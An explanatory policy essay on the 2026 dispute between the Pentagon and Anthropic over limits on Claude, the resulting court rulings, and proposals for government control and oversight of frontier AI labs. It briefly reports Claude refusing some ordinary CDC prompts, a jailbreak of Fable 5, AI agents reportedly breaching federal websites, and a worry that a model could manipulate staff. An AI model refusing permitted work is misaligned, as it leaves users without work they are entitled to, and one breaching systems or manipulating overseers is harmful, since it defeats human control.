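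The Pentagon also came to doubt that Claude would work when needed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to fear that the company might disable its software.

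Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers who might compromise government systems. Alternatively, he might use compulsory production powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the second implied that the government needed Claude despite the danger alleged in the first.

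Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the contractor ban.

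The paperwork came afterward. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and told him "we are very close here".

### What each side was defending

The Pentagon saw the dispute as a matter of civilian control. In its view, a company that adds its own limits to those in the law takes some of the elected government's power, though no one voted to give it that power. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

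According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If he remembered the meeting correctly, the offer was impractical, because a commander can't plan an operation that depends on reaching a supplier who might not be available.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only outsider to file a brief for the government in the appeals court, makes a more moderate version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor that becomes critical to a mission and still reserves control over lawful military uses.

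Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. Anthropic claimed no general right to supervise the military, and Amodei defended its two exceptions on different grounds.

His case against autonomous warfare was technical. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. An aircraft maker that warns against a maneuver its plane cannot survive is not interfering with the air force, and the maker usually knows the plane's weaknesses best. But this argument weakens as models improve, and the Pentagon, which runs its own tests of each new model, might reasonably say that it can judge when Claude is ready.

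Anthropic argued against mass surveillance on the grounds that AI changes what the government can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The democratic objection is stronger here, because updating the law is a job for Congress. Anthropic's best reply is that declining to help does not overrule Congress, since the government remained free to build a surveillance system itself or buy one from someone else.

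The Pentagon's position also depends heavily on the word "lawful." Before a court hears a case, a lawyer in the executive branch usually decides what is lawful, as happened with the boat strikes. An any-lawful-use clause therefore moves that decision from the vendor to lawyers who work for the president. If the decision concerns a secret surveillance program, a judge might never review it.

### How much of a veto Anthropic had

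Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the written limits on Claude Gov, could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. If officials had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak, if at all. Michael warned the court on 17 March that the company might shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions.

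The risk from new versions is more serious. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values and refuse certain tasks, so each new version could carry limits that are not in any contract. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

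The Pentagon can test a new version of a model and decline to install it. But government lawyers argued that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would hardware, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. Lin accepted that AI models are hard to inspect, but pointed out that this is true of every lab's models, not just Anthropic's.

The government's argument raises a problem for a government AI project. If the Pentagon cannot tell what a vendor has trained into a model, even with full access to it, Congress and the courts have little chance of telling what the executive branch has trained into its own model.

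### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Defense policy law for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
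| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

Lin, a Biden appointee, had temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In August she ruled that the older law covers covert acts such as hacking, and that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped steps meant to prevent misuse of the label. Its rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

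She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials also had not acted as if they feared sabotage. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cybersecurity.

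Lin did not accept all of Anthropic's arguments. The company challenged Trump's order to the agencies using the principle behind the steel seizure case, that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the power to give the order. Her ruling also left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

The D.C. Circuit's judges had seemed less receptive from the start. MeriTalk reported that on 8 April they refused to suspend the second designation while they considered the case, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) described Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, as doubtful at the May hearing that a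 court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. His argument depends on the word "manipulate" in the statute. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse a task, and so denies the Pentagon that function. Katsas saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

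This reading seems to fit every AI developer, since all the leading labs train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The statute also requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" instead of examining how each contractor used Claude. That leaves the secretary a great deal of discretion over which labs to exclude.

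Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress said about the threats it had in mind.

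### Why the courts disagreed

The difference in wording between the two laws explains part of the split. The narrower law refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which suggests an enemy, while the other refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, which could be almost anyone. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Both designations came from the same decision in March, and the government defended both largely with Michael's memo. Lin concluded that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for criticizing the government, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that he had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term.

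Each court has evidence on its side. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic refused the clause, and this timing supports the D.C. Circuit. Other evidence supports Lin. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years without calling them a threat, and Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Trump's ban also extended to agencies with no role in national security, such as the housing finance regulator. The refused clause explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it does not explain very well why those agencies had to stop using it.

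The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) said that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. Lin held that the Constitution required a hearing first, because the government had shown no real urgency. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department needed to move quickly. It added that any breach of the statute's notice rules did no harm, since Anthropic made its case later and Hegseth rejected it on 3 June. This reasoning is weak because Hegseth had publicly called his decision final on 27 February, so by June he was reviewing a decision of his own that he could not easily reverse.

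On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also objects that it, an American company, received less protection than groups the government accuses of terrorism, which get notice and a chance to respond unless the government shows a particular need to act first.

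The full court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force for now, and contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

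### What the refusal cost and what it achieved

Anthropic told Lin that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

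Anthropic has survived the dispute. The government cited its growing revenue and rising valuation as proof that the label did little damage, though Lin replied that her injunction had prevented the worst of it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Most of Anthropic's customers are outside the military, so it could afford to refuse, but a lab that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income might have signed.

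The Pentagon could withstand the refusal too. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei, who was hardly a neutral judge of a competitor, dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". The speed of the deal supports Hegseth's boast in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Even if Anthropic wins a rehearing, the Pentagon will have little reason to switch back.

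Rival labs weakened Anthropic's refusal by offering the Pentagon a substitute. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers kept selling to the Pentagon.

Anthropic's refusal meant that the Pentagon could not count on Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it did not prevent the Pentagon from using other AI systems for them. This is a much weaker check on the chain of command than a court order, and weaker even than an officer's refusal in the middle of an operation, because the government has time to find a replacement. It is also blunt. Amodei objected to a contract term that covered every future order, so nobody had to decide whether any particular order was wrong.

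Anthropic's refusal achieved more as a warning. Before February, the any-lawful-use rule was a few lines in a Pentagon strategy memo. By the fall, two courts had examined it, and former judges, retired officers and civil liberties groups had filed briefs about it. Voters and members of Congress who want a law on AI surveillance now know that the Pentagon refused a contractual ban on such surveillance. They would have been much less likely to hear about this if Anthropic had signed quietly.

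Lin blocked the first designation after 23 days, but the second stayed in force while the D.C. Circuit took almost seven months to rule on it. By comparison, the Supreme Court settled the steel seizure case in under eight weeks. The full court may take many more months to rule on the second designation, though a company with lawyers and cash can wait that long.

### The same refusal inside a government project

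If Anthropic's researchers had worked for The Project, they would have had no contract to write their two exceptions into, only internal rules that the president could drop.

Employees of a government project would have found it harder to sue. Anthropic could sue because the government had damaged its reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, but an employee who disagrees with a policy usually has no such claim. Government employees also have weaker speech rights. Lin explained that when the government acts as an employer, courts balance a worker's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations well. She declined to apply this test to Anthropic because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. A project scientist who criticized a surveillance program in the press would probably face this less protective test, and secrecy rules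 might prevent the scientist from speaking in the first place.

Companies in a consortium of contractors could still go to court. But if the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" stands, a defense secretary could threaten any company that trained its models to refuse an order, even one the company considered dangerous.

A classified project would also leave less on the public record. The government publicly filed all its internal papers about the designation. Lin could therefore compare Michael's description of a "hostile" company with the friendly email he sent two days later, which strengthened her conclusion that the stated reasons were a pretext. A judge might be able to review such papers from a classified project in private, but only after someone who knew about the order had found a way to bring a case.

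Merging the labs into a single project would strengthen a collective refusal by their researchers. If they all declined to build a surveillance system, the president could not quickly buy one elsewhere, because OpenAI would no longer be a separate company. For a while, this could give the project's staff more bargaining power than Anthropic had, provided they acted together. They would lose that advantage once AI systems could do their work.

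Congress would keep its formal powers over a government project. It also had a role in the Anthropic case, because the older supply chain law required Hegseth to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they were inadequate. He sent them six identical letters that left out the explanation. The government argued in court that the omission was harmless, and Lin's order does not mention any committee asking for more.

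## Government control of AI labs without a takeover

The Pentagon put heavy pressure on Anthropic without owning a share of it. Some AI governance researchers had predicted in 2024 that government control would grow in roughly this way, through a process they called soft nationalization. They expected officials to use separate policy levers and add more as new national security concerns arose, and they rejected Aschenbrenner's picture of one merged project.

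Their main reason was the size of the industry. Frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people working on it. Companies such as Google and Microsoft had also built AI into the rest of their businesses, so a seizure would hurt shareholders and provoke lawsuits. Many officials credit the American lead in AI to private competition, which they would not want to end. The researchers thought a president who could get enough control from a few policy levers would have little reason to seize the labs. They treated full nationalization as a last resort. In one of their scenarios, set in 2035, the government buys out a single biotech startup whose AI can design viruses that target particular people. The government also bans work on the technique nationwide and requires licenses for related research.

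### What each lever controls

Some policy tools only let officials see what a lab is doing. Others let them forbid certain activities, and a few let them give the lab orders.

| Lever | Mild form | Strong form | Power it gives officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Incident reports | Permanent government staff inside the lab | See |
| Management | Advisers to the lab's leaders | Government-appointed executives | Order, in the strong form |
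| Joint work | A contract for one system | Lab teams moved into a federal agency | Order, within the contract or agency |
| Limits on training | Reports of large training runs | A ban above a set size | See, then forbid |
| Limits on customers and uses | Lists of customers | The government as sole distributor | See, then forbid, then order |
| Computing power | A registry of chips | Government ownership of data centers | See, then forbid, then order |
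| Staff | Security clearances | Conscription of researchers | Forbid, then order |
| Research secrecy | Sharing of key findings | Classification | See, then forbid |
| Security and containment | Outside audits | A government off switch | See, then forbid |
| Ownership | A minority stake | A majority stake or full purchase | Order, with enough votes |
| Taxes and profit caps | A special tax | A cap on investors' returns | None over the lab's decisions |

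The milder forms of government control mostly leave a lab's own managers in charge. But an official who can forbid something can also use that power to bargain, for example by approving a training run only if the lab first accepts the Pentagon's contract terms.

One reader thought the researchers had used the word "nationalization" too broadly, since most American industries face plenty of regulation but aren't called nationalized. The researchers agreed that it was a poor name for monitoring alone. The term fits better once officials can decide what a lab builds or releases.

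So far Washington has mostly used powers that let it observe AI labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that control will grow in stages, beginning with reporting rules, followed by government permission for some training and releases, and then classified work inside the labs. An executive order in June 2026 rejected licenses for frontier models but created a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access before release. Some AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect this access.

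Officials also had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, because they believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review found it unclear who had the authority to decide, and described agencies and companies improvising together. Although the restriction was public, people could not easily tell which official to hold responsible for it.

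A new task force may clarify the lines of authority. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group held its first official meeting on 15 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair and will build a system for labs to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

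### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the strongest compulsory tool already in law. It lets a president require a company to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include space in a data center. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison for the people responsible. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and it can narrow them at each renewal.

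The Defense Production Act no longer lets a president seize a company's property. It did when Truman seized the steel mills, but the Supreme Court noted that he had not met its conditions. Congress let that power expire in 1953.

The act probably covers an AI system that a lab already sells. The Pentagon would have a good case for getting more computing time on such a model ahead of commercial customers. The dispute is over whether the Pentagon could demand the model on different terms, as Hegseth threatened to do with Claude. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that a model without safeguards is a product it has never sold, while the government could answer that it wants the same model with one clause removed from the contract.

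This answer would be much weaker if the safeguards were trained into the model, because removing them could take weeks of skilled work on something the lab did not want to make. A lab might also argue that its choices about what a model will say are protected speech. The government would reply that the act covers services as well as goods, and that a weapons maker cannot refuse an order by calling its designs speech. The Anthropic cases did not settle the question because Hegseth used the supply chain label instead of the act.

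The act is also poorly suited to keeping a model from the public. A president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense before using the act's priority and allocation powers to control its general distribution in the civilian market. Software that a company can copy at almost no cost is hard to call scarce, although the chips that run it may qualify.

Presidents can also use the act to gather information. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on it to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Critics thought this stretched a law meant for wartime production. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

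### Sharing profits and sharing command

In June 2026 the debate turned to ownership. Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make Americans partners in the companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan under which OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to households. White House officials had reportedly discussed the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. In July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government a 5 percent stake, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

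A fund that only collects dividends from AI labs would share their profits without giving anyone the authority to decide what a lab trains or to stop an improper order. It could even weaken oversight, because a president who had promised households a yearly check would lose popularity by restricting the companies that paid for it.

On 18 June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public voting power as well as dividends from the largest AI companies. It would take half their stock through a one-time tax paid in shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. An independent seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

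The essay *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) distinguishes the bill's two aims, controlling AI companies and sharing their gains. It praises both but prefers a different way to achieve them. Under Sanders's plan, the government would hold as many board seats as the other owners combined, so the government's commission could block a decision but would usually need the other owners' support to pass one. If the commission stayed independent, it would be an external check on the companies, and perhaps on a president pressing them to do something improper. If the president could fire its members at will, he or she would gain half the board votes at every major lab.

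The most radical proposal came from Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), a column published on 30 October. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that no oligarch should hold. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), says the owners should get nothing for their companies. In it, he calls the matter "a sovereignty question" and names the Defense Production Act as the law to use.

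That act no longer authorizes confiscation, and the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Ackerman also objects that AI is "embedding itself within the Security State". A seizure by the president would bring the companies further into the security state, unless Congress first created another public owner.

### Thierer's case against government control

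Adam Thierer rejects all these plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets discover good ideas by letting many firms try and fail, whereas officials who own part of an industry have to pick winners, and companies then compete for political favor. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to reform it, concluded that the industry had captured the board so thoroughly that the agency had to be abolished. Thierer adds that state direction would deprive the United States of the private investment and competition that put it ahead of other countries.

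Thierer also argues that a government with a stake in an AI company could pressure it to change its model's answers, which influence what people read and learn. He points to U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration holds a "golden share", a special share with powers over certain decisions. It used that share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Even a small stake can therefore transfer command over a decision that matters to the president, if it carries the right powers.

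Thierer is less convincing when he treats all government stakes alike, because a fund with no votes cannot make a company keep a plant open. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations, which would avoid the conflict of interest in owning a company while regulating it. But the Pentagon had no stake in Anthropic when it demanded new terms, so avoiding government ownership would not stop the government from giving orders.

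### When an action needs two approvals

Private ownership might still protect the public if important actions needed approval from both the company and the government. This dual veto came up in discussion of the Open Global Investment model, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that private companies open to investors worldwide should develop AGI under their host government's laws. Governments could choose to buy shares. In an AGI Manhattan Project, important actions would need only the government's approval.

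As an illustration, suppose a president and a chief executive would each approve one in five harmful proposals. If they judge independently, both will approve only one in 25. If the company always does what the president wants, one in five will go ahead, the same share as in a government project.

The events of 2026 suggest that the government's veto is much stronger than the company's. Officials could restrict Fable 5 even though Anthropic thought it was ready for release. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon punished it and bought from other suppliers. If a president could use the Defense Production Act to force a lab to retrain a model, the government would no longer need the lab's consent.

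A company also needs to exercise its veto before it delivers a model, because once the Pentagon had Claude Gov, it did not need Anthropic's approval for each order. Government share ownership could weaken the veto further, since a president who controlled enough votes to replace the chief executive would in effect hold both vetoes.

Coercing a lab would be harder if foreign shareholders persuaded their own governments to object, or if the lab had enough other customers, or a sympathetic enough judge, to hold out as Anthropic did. But a dual veto offers no protection when a president and a chief executive want the same improper thing, and Aschenbrenner's critics worry about both of them.

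### The 2024 timetable in December 2026

| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Expected | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | Has come about |
| Officials grow somber and consider an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026 or 2027 | Partly |
| The government's AGI project is running | 2027 or 2028 | Has not come about; not yet due |
| An intelligence explosion is under way | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |
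| Superintelligence exists | By 2030 | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI's abilities has held up better than his forecast of the mood in Washington. Some officials are alarmed, though. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review also cites reports that the National Security Agency has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which is close to the military use he expected.

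On 29 September, Trump published an AI accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The commitments are voluntary, though Trump calls them "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

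Trump has also said he would not nationalize the leading labs, the step Aschenbrenner's critics fear most, though he "might" take shares in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Asked about reports that OpenAI's AI agents had breached federal websites, he threatened companies with penalties. The reported breaches were a mild version of the shock that Aschenbrenner thought could quickly change the mood. They did not lead to a takeover, though an attack on a power grid still might.

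It is too early to rule out The Project. The labs remain separate, but Aschenbrenner did not expect the project to be running before 2027. He also allowed for a joint venture built on defense contracts, which could grow out of the levers the government already uses. A merger of the labs' leading researchers under one director would distinguish The Project from soft nationalization. If several labs are still training their own frontier models at the end of 2028, the researchers who predicted soft nationalization will have been right about the form of government control, however many instructions those labs take from Washington.

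## Plans that try to build checks into a government project

If the labs do merge, much will depend on the law or order that sets up the merged project. Aschenbrenner left its chain of command for others to work out. Three later documents discuss a government AGI project, but they differ greatly in how much attention they give to restraining it.

The first of ten key recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on China, and all 12 members approved the report. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the firm Gladstone AI, published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025, after a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and lab researchers. Sarah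 Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* followed later that year. It takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, and discusses how to make centralization less dangerous if it happens.

| Question | Commission | Gladstone AI | Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order? | The executive branch, with no official or agency named | Project leaders, probably under the Department of Energy, with several signatures on major decisions | A board of technical experts and named executive officials |
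| Who carries it out? | AI, cloud and data center companies under contract | Frontier labs in partnership with the government | Technical teams of government staff and contractors |
| Who may refuse? | No answer | No right to refuse, but protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems | Any technical worker can pause a training run |
| Who outside can see it? | No answer | An oversight team that talks to researchers, with no statement of whom it answers to | Inspectors general, Congress's audit office, and Congress through reports |
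| Who outside can stop it, or remove the commander? | No answer | An open question | The board can block training, but no one is named to remove the commander |

### Money and priority without a commander

The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a "DX rating" for AI supplies, the highest rank for a priority order under the Defense Production Act.

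Both provisions would strengthen whoever ran the project. Multiyear contracts would give legislators fewer regular occasions to ask what they were paying for. The rating could delay chip deliveries to labs outside the project, which would weaken the rivals best able to notice wrongdoing inside it.

The recommendation includes no inspector, board or duty to report, so a president would have no such checks to suspend. If the president told the project's head to stop briefing Congress, the order might break some general law, but no rule written for the project. Congress could threaten to cut the project's funding if it knew enough to object.

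The commission did include a reporting requirement in its recommendation on export controls, which would have the Commerce Department inform congressional committees within 30 days of licensing a sale to a company on the government's trade blacklist. If Congress had adopted that recommendation and the one on the AGI project as written, it would have had a firmer right to be told about a shipment of restricted chips than about the project.

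The same report also describes the danger of an unchecked leader. It says China has few avenues left for dissent, and that it is now "unlikely that anyone could dissuade Xi" from a step that risked catastrophic war. The chapter behind the recommendation, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), instead explains the urgency, predicting that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power far into the century.

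In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program, said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, but "we sort of left that to the executive branch." When the interviewer asked about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the United States had the capability than China, without saying who in the United States should command it.

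Kuiken also compared the program to Apollo, since the government used contractors for both the moon landing and the bomb. But NASA ran Apollo largely in public and defended its budget before Congress every year, while the Manhattan Project's leaders hid their budget. A commission that wanted both speed and scrutiny could have asked for a program like Apollo.

This plan would cause the least delay of the three, but the executive branch would write the rules for its own project, perhaps after signing the contracts.

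### Several signatures and an ombudsman

The Harrises worry much more about who ends up in charge. They warn that a political appointee who happened to oversee a superintelligence project for four years might wield more power than any leader in history. They want safeguards in place before they are needed, modeled on those for nuclear weapons.

The Harrises call for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command so that "no single person or group can wield this technology unchecked". This is an odd lesson, because the president alone can order a nuclear launch, without anyone's agreement. The nuclear chain of command is a better model for proving that an order is genuine. The Harrises also use it to argue for sorting decisions by urgency. A few people could make narrow, fast decisions during a cyber operation, as some commanders have had advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Weightier decisions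 would go to someone more accountable to voters.

The most concrete check in these plans applies to major decisions, such as whether to start a training run that might produce a weapon and might also be hard to control. These decisions would probably require signatures from separate leaders representing strategy, security and control of the AI.

Suppose the president wants the run and the leader responsible for AI control won't sign. The president could order the project to go ahead with the other signatures, or replace the holdout with an acting official who would sign. The Harrises propose nothing to protect the holdout's job. It would help if the computers needed a code from each leader to start, and *America's Superintelligence Project* does ask what codes and keys the project should use, but the replacement would presumably inherit the holdout's code. The signature requirement would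 still delay the run somewhat and create a witness, neither of which the commission's plan would do.

A former senior intelligence executive suggested another safeguard, an "ombudsman" for AI control. This full-time technical expert would have some authority over development and deployment across the project and would report directly to its leaders. The arrangement would work well if the leaders were honest but rushed and a subordinate had buried a warning. But reporting to the project's leaders would not help if the project's head told the ombudsman to drop the matter.

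The Harrises have a better idea for getting around managers, which is to have the oversight team talk to researchers directly and constantly. They propose this because dozens of people in labs and government told them that some labs use their policy staff to filter what officials learn. Direct contact would make it harder for a lab to deceive the government. It would do less to stop the government from deceiving Congress, because their chapter on the chain of command does not say that the team would report to any legislator, and a president could tell a team inside the executive branch to keep its findings there. The Harrises say the project must answer to elected representatives, but they leave open how it would do so and how anyone could remove a compromised leader.

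The Harrises' funding plan might weaken Congress further. They expect private investors to pay for most of the AI development, because the large cloud companies were already on course to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025. That is almost a fifth of what Congress appropriates each year for discretionary programs. The government would pay for security, AI control and oversight. The Harrises prefer "no-year" money, which does not expire, and admit that Congress gives up some of its power over a budget by granting it. A worse problem is that if Congress withheld the government's share to restrain the president, it would cut funding for the safeguards while investors kept paying for the AI.

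The Harrises acknowledge that oversight slows the work down and that each extra person who knows about a major decision could leak it. Their proposed project would also run offensive operations against Chinese AI efforts from its first day, which would give officials more reasons to keep Congress out. But they think a public commitment to democratic oversight would help the United States win allies, since China could not credibly match it.

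In *Securing Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about their work, they described a problem with too many constraints, since superintelligence may be impossible to control and they see no possible deal with China under present conditions. The host, Nathan Labenz, had concluded from the same findings that the security holes, the compromises of American values and the centralization of power were reason enough to avoid a national project and try to rebuild trust with China, however poor the odds.

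### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed answers, and hers is the only plan of the three that lets junior staff stop anything. She borrows from Toyota, whose assembly workers can pull a cord to halt the line when they see a fault. In her version:

1. A worker who suspects an extreme and imminent danger tells a designated senior colleague, who halts the training run. This colleague stays away from the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
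2. The worker justifies the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams, perhaps within an hour.
3. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior executive official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether training resumes.

The president could also order an immediate halt alone, but would need the board to restart the run. The power to halt a run is much safer to give one person than the power to start a nuclear attack, which the president already has.

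The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints: before training, after its first large stage, before the project used the model internally, and before the model gained access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

Her model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. That board can only make recommendations, but Congress would pass a law making the AGI board's decisions binding on the project.

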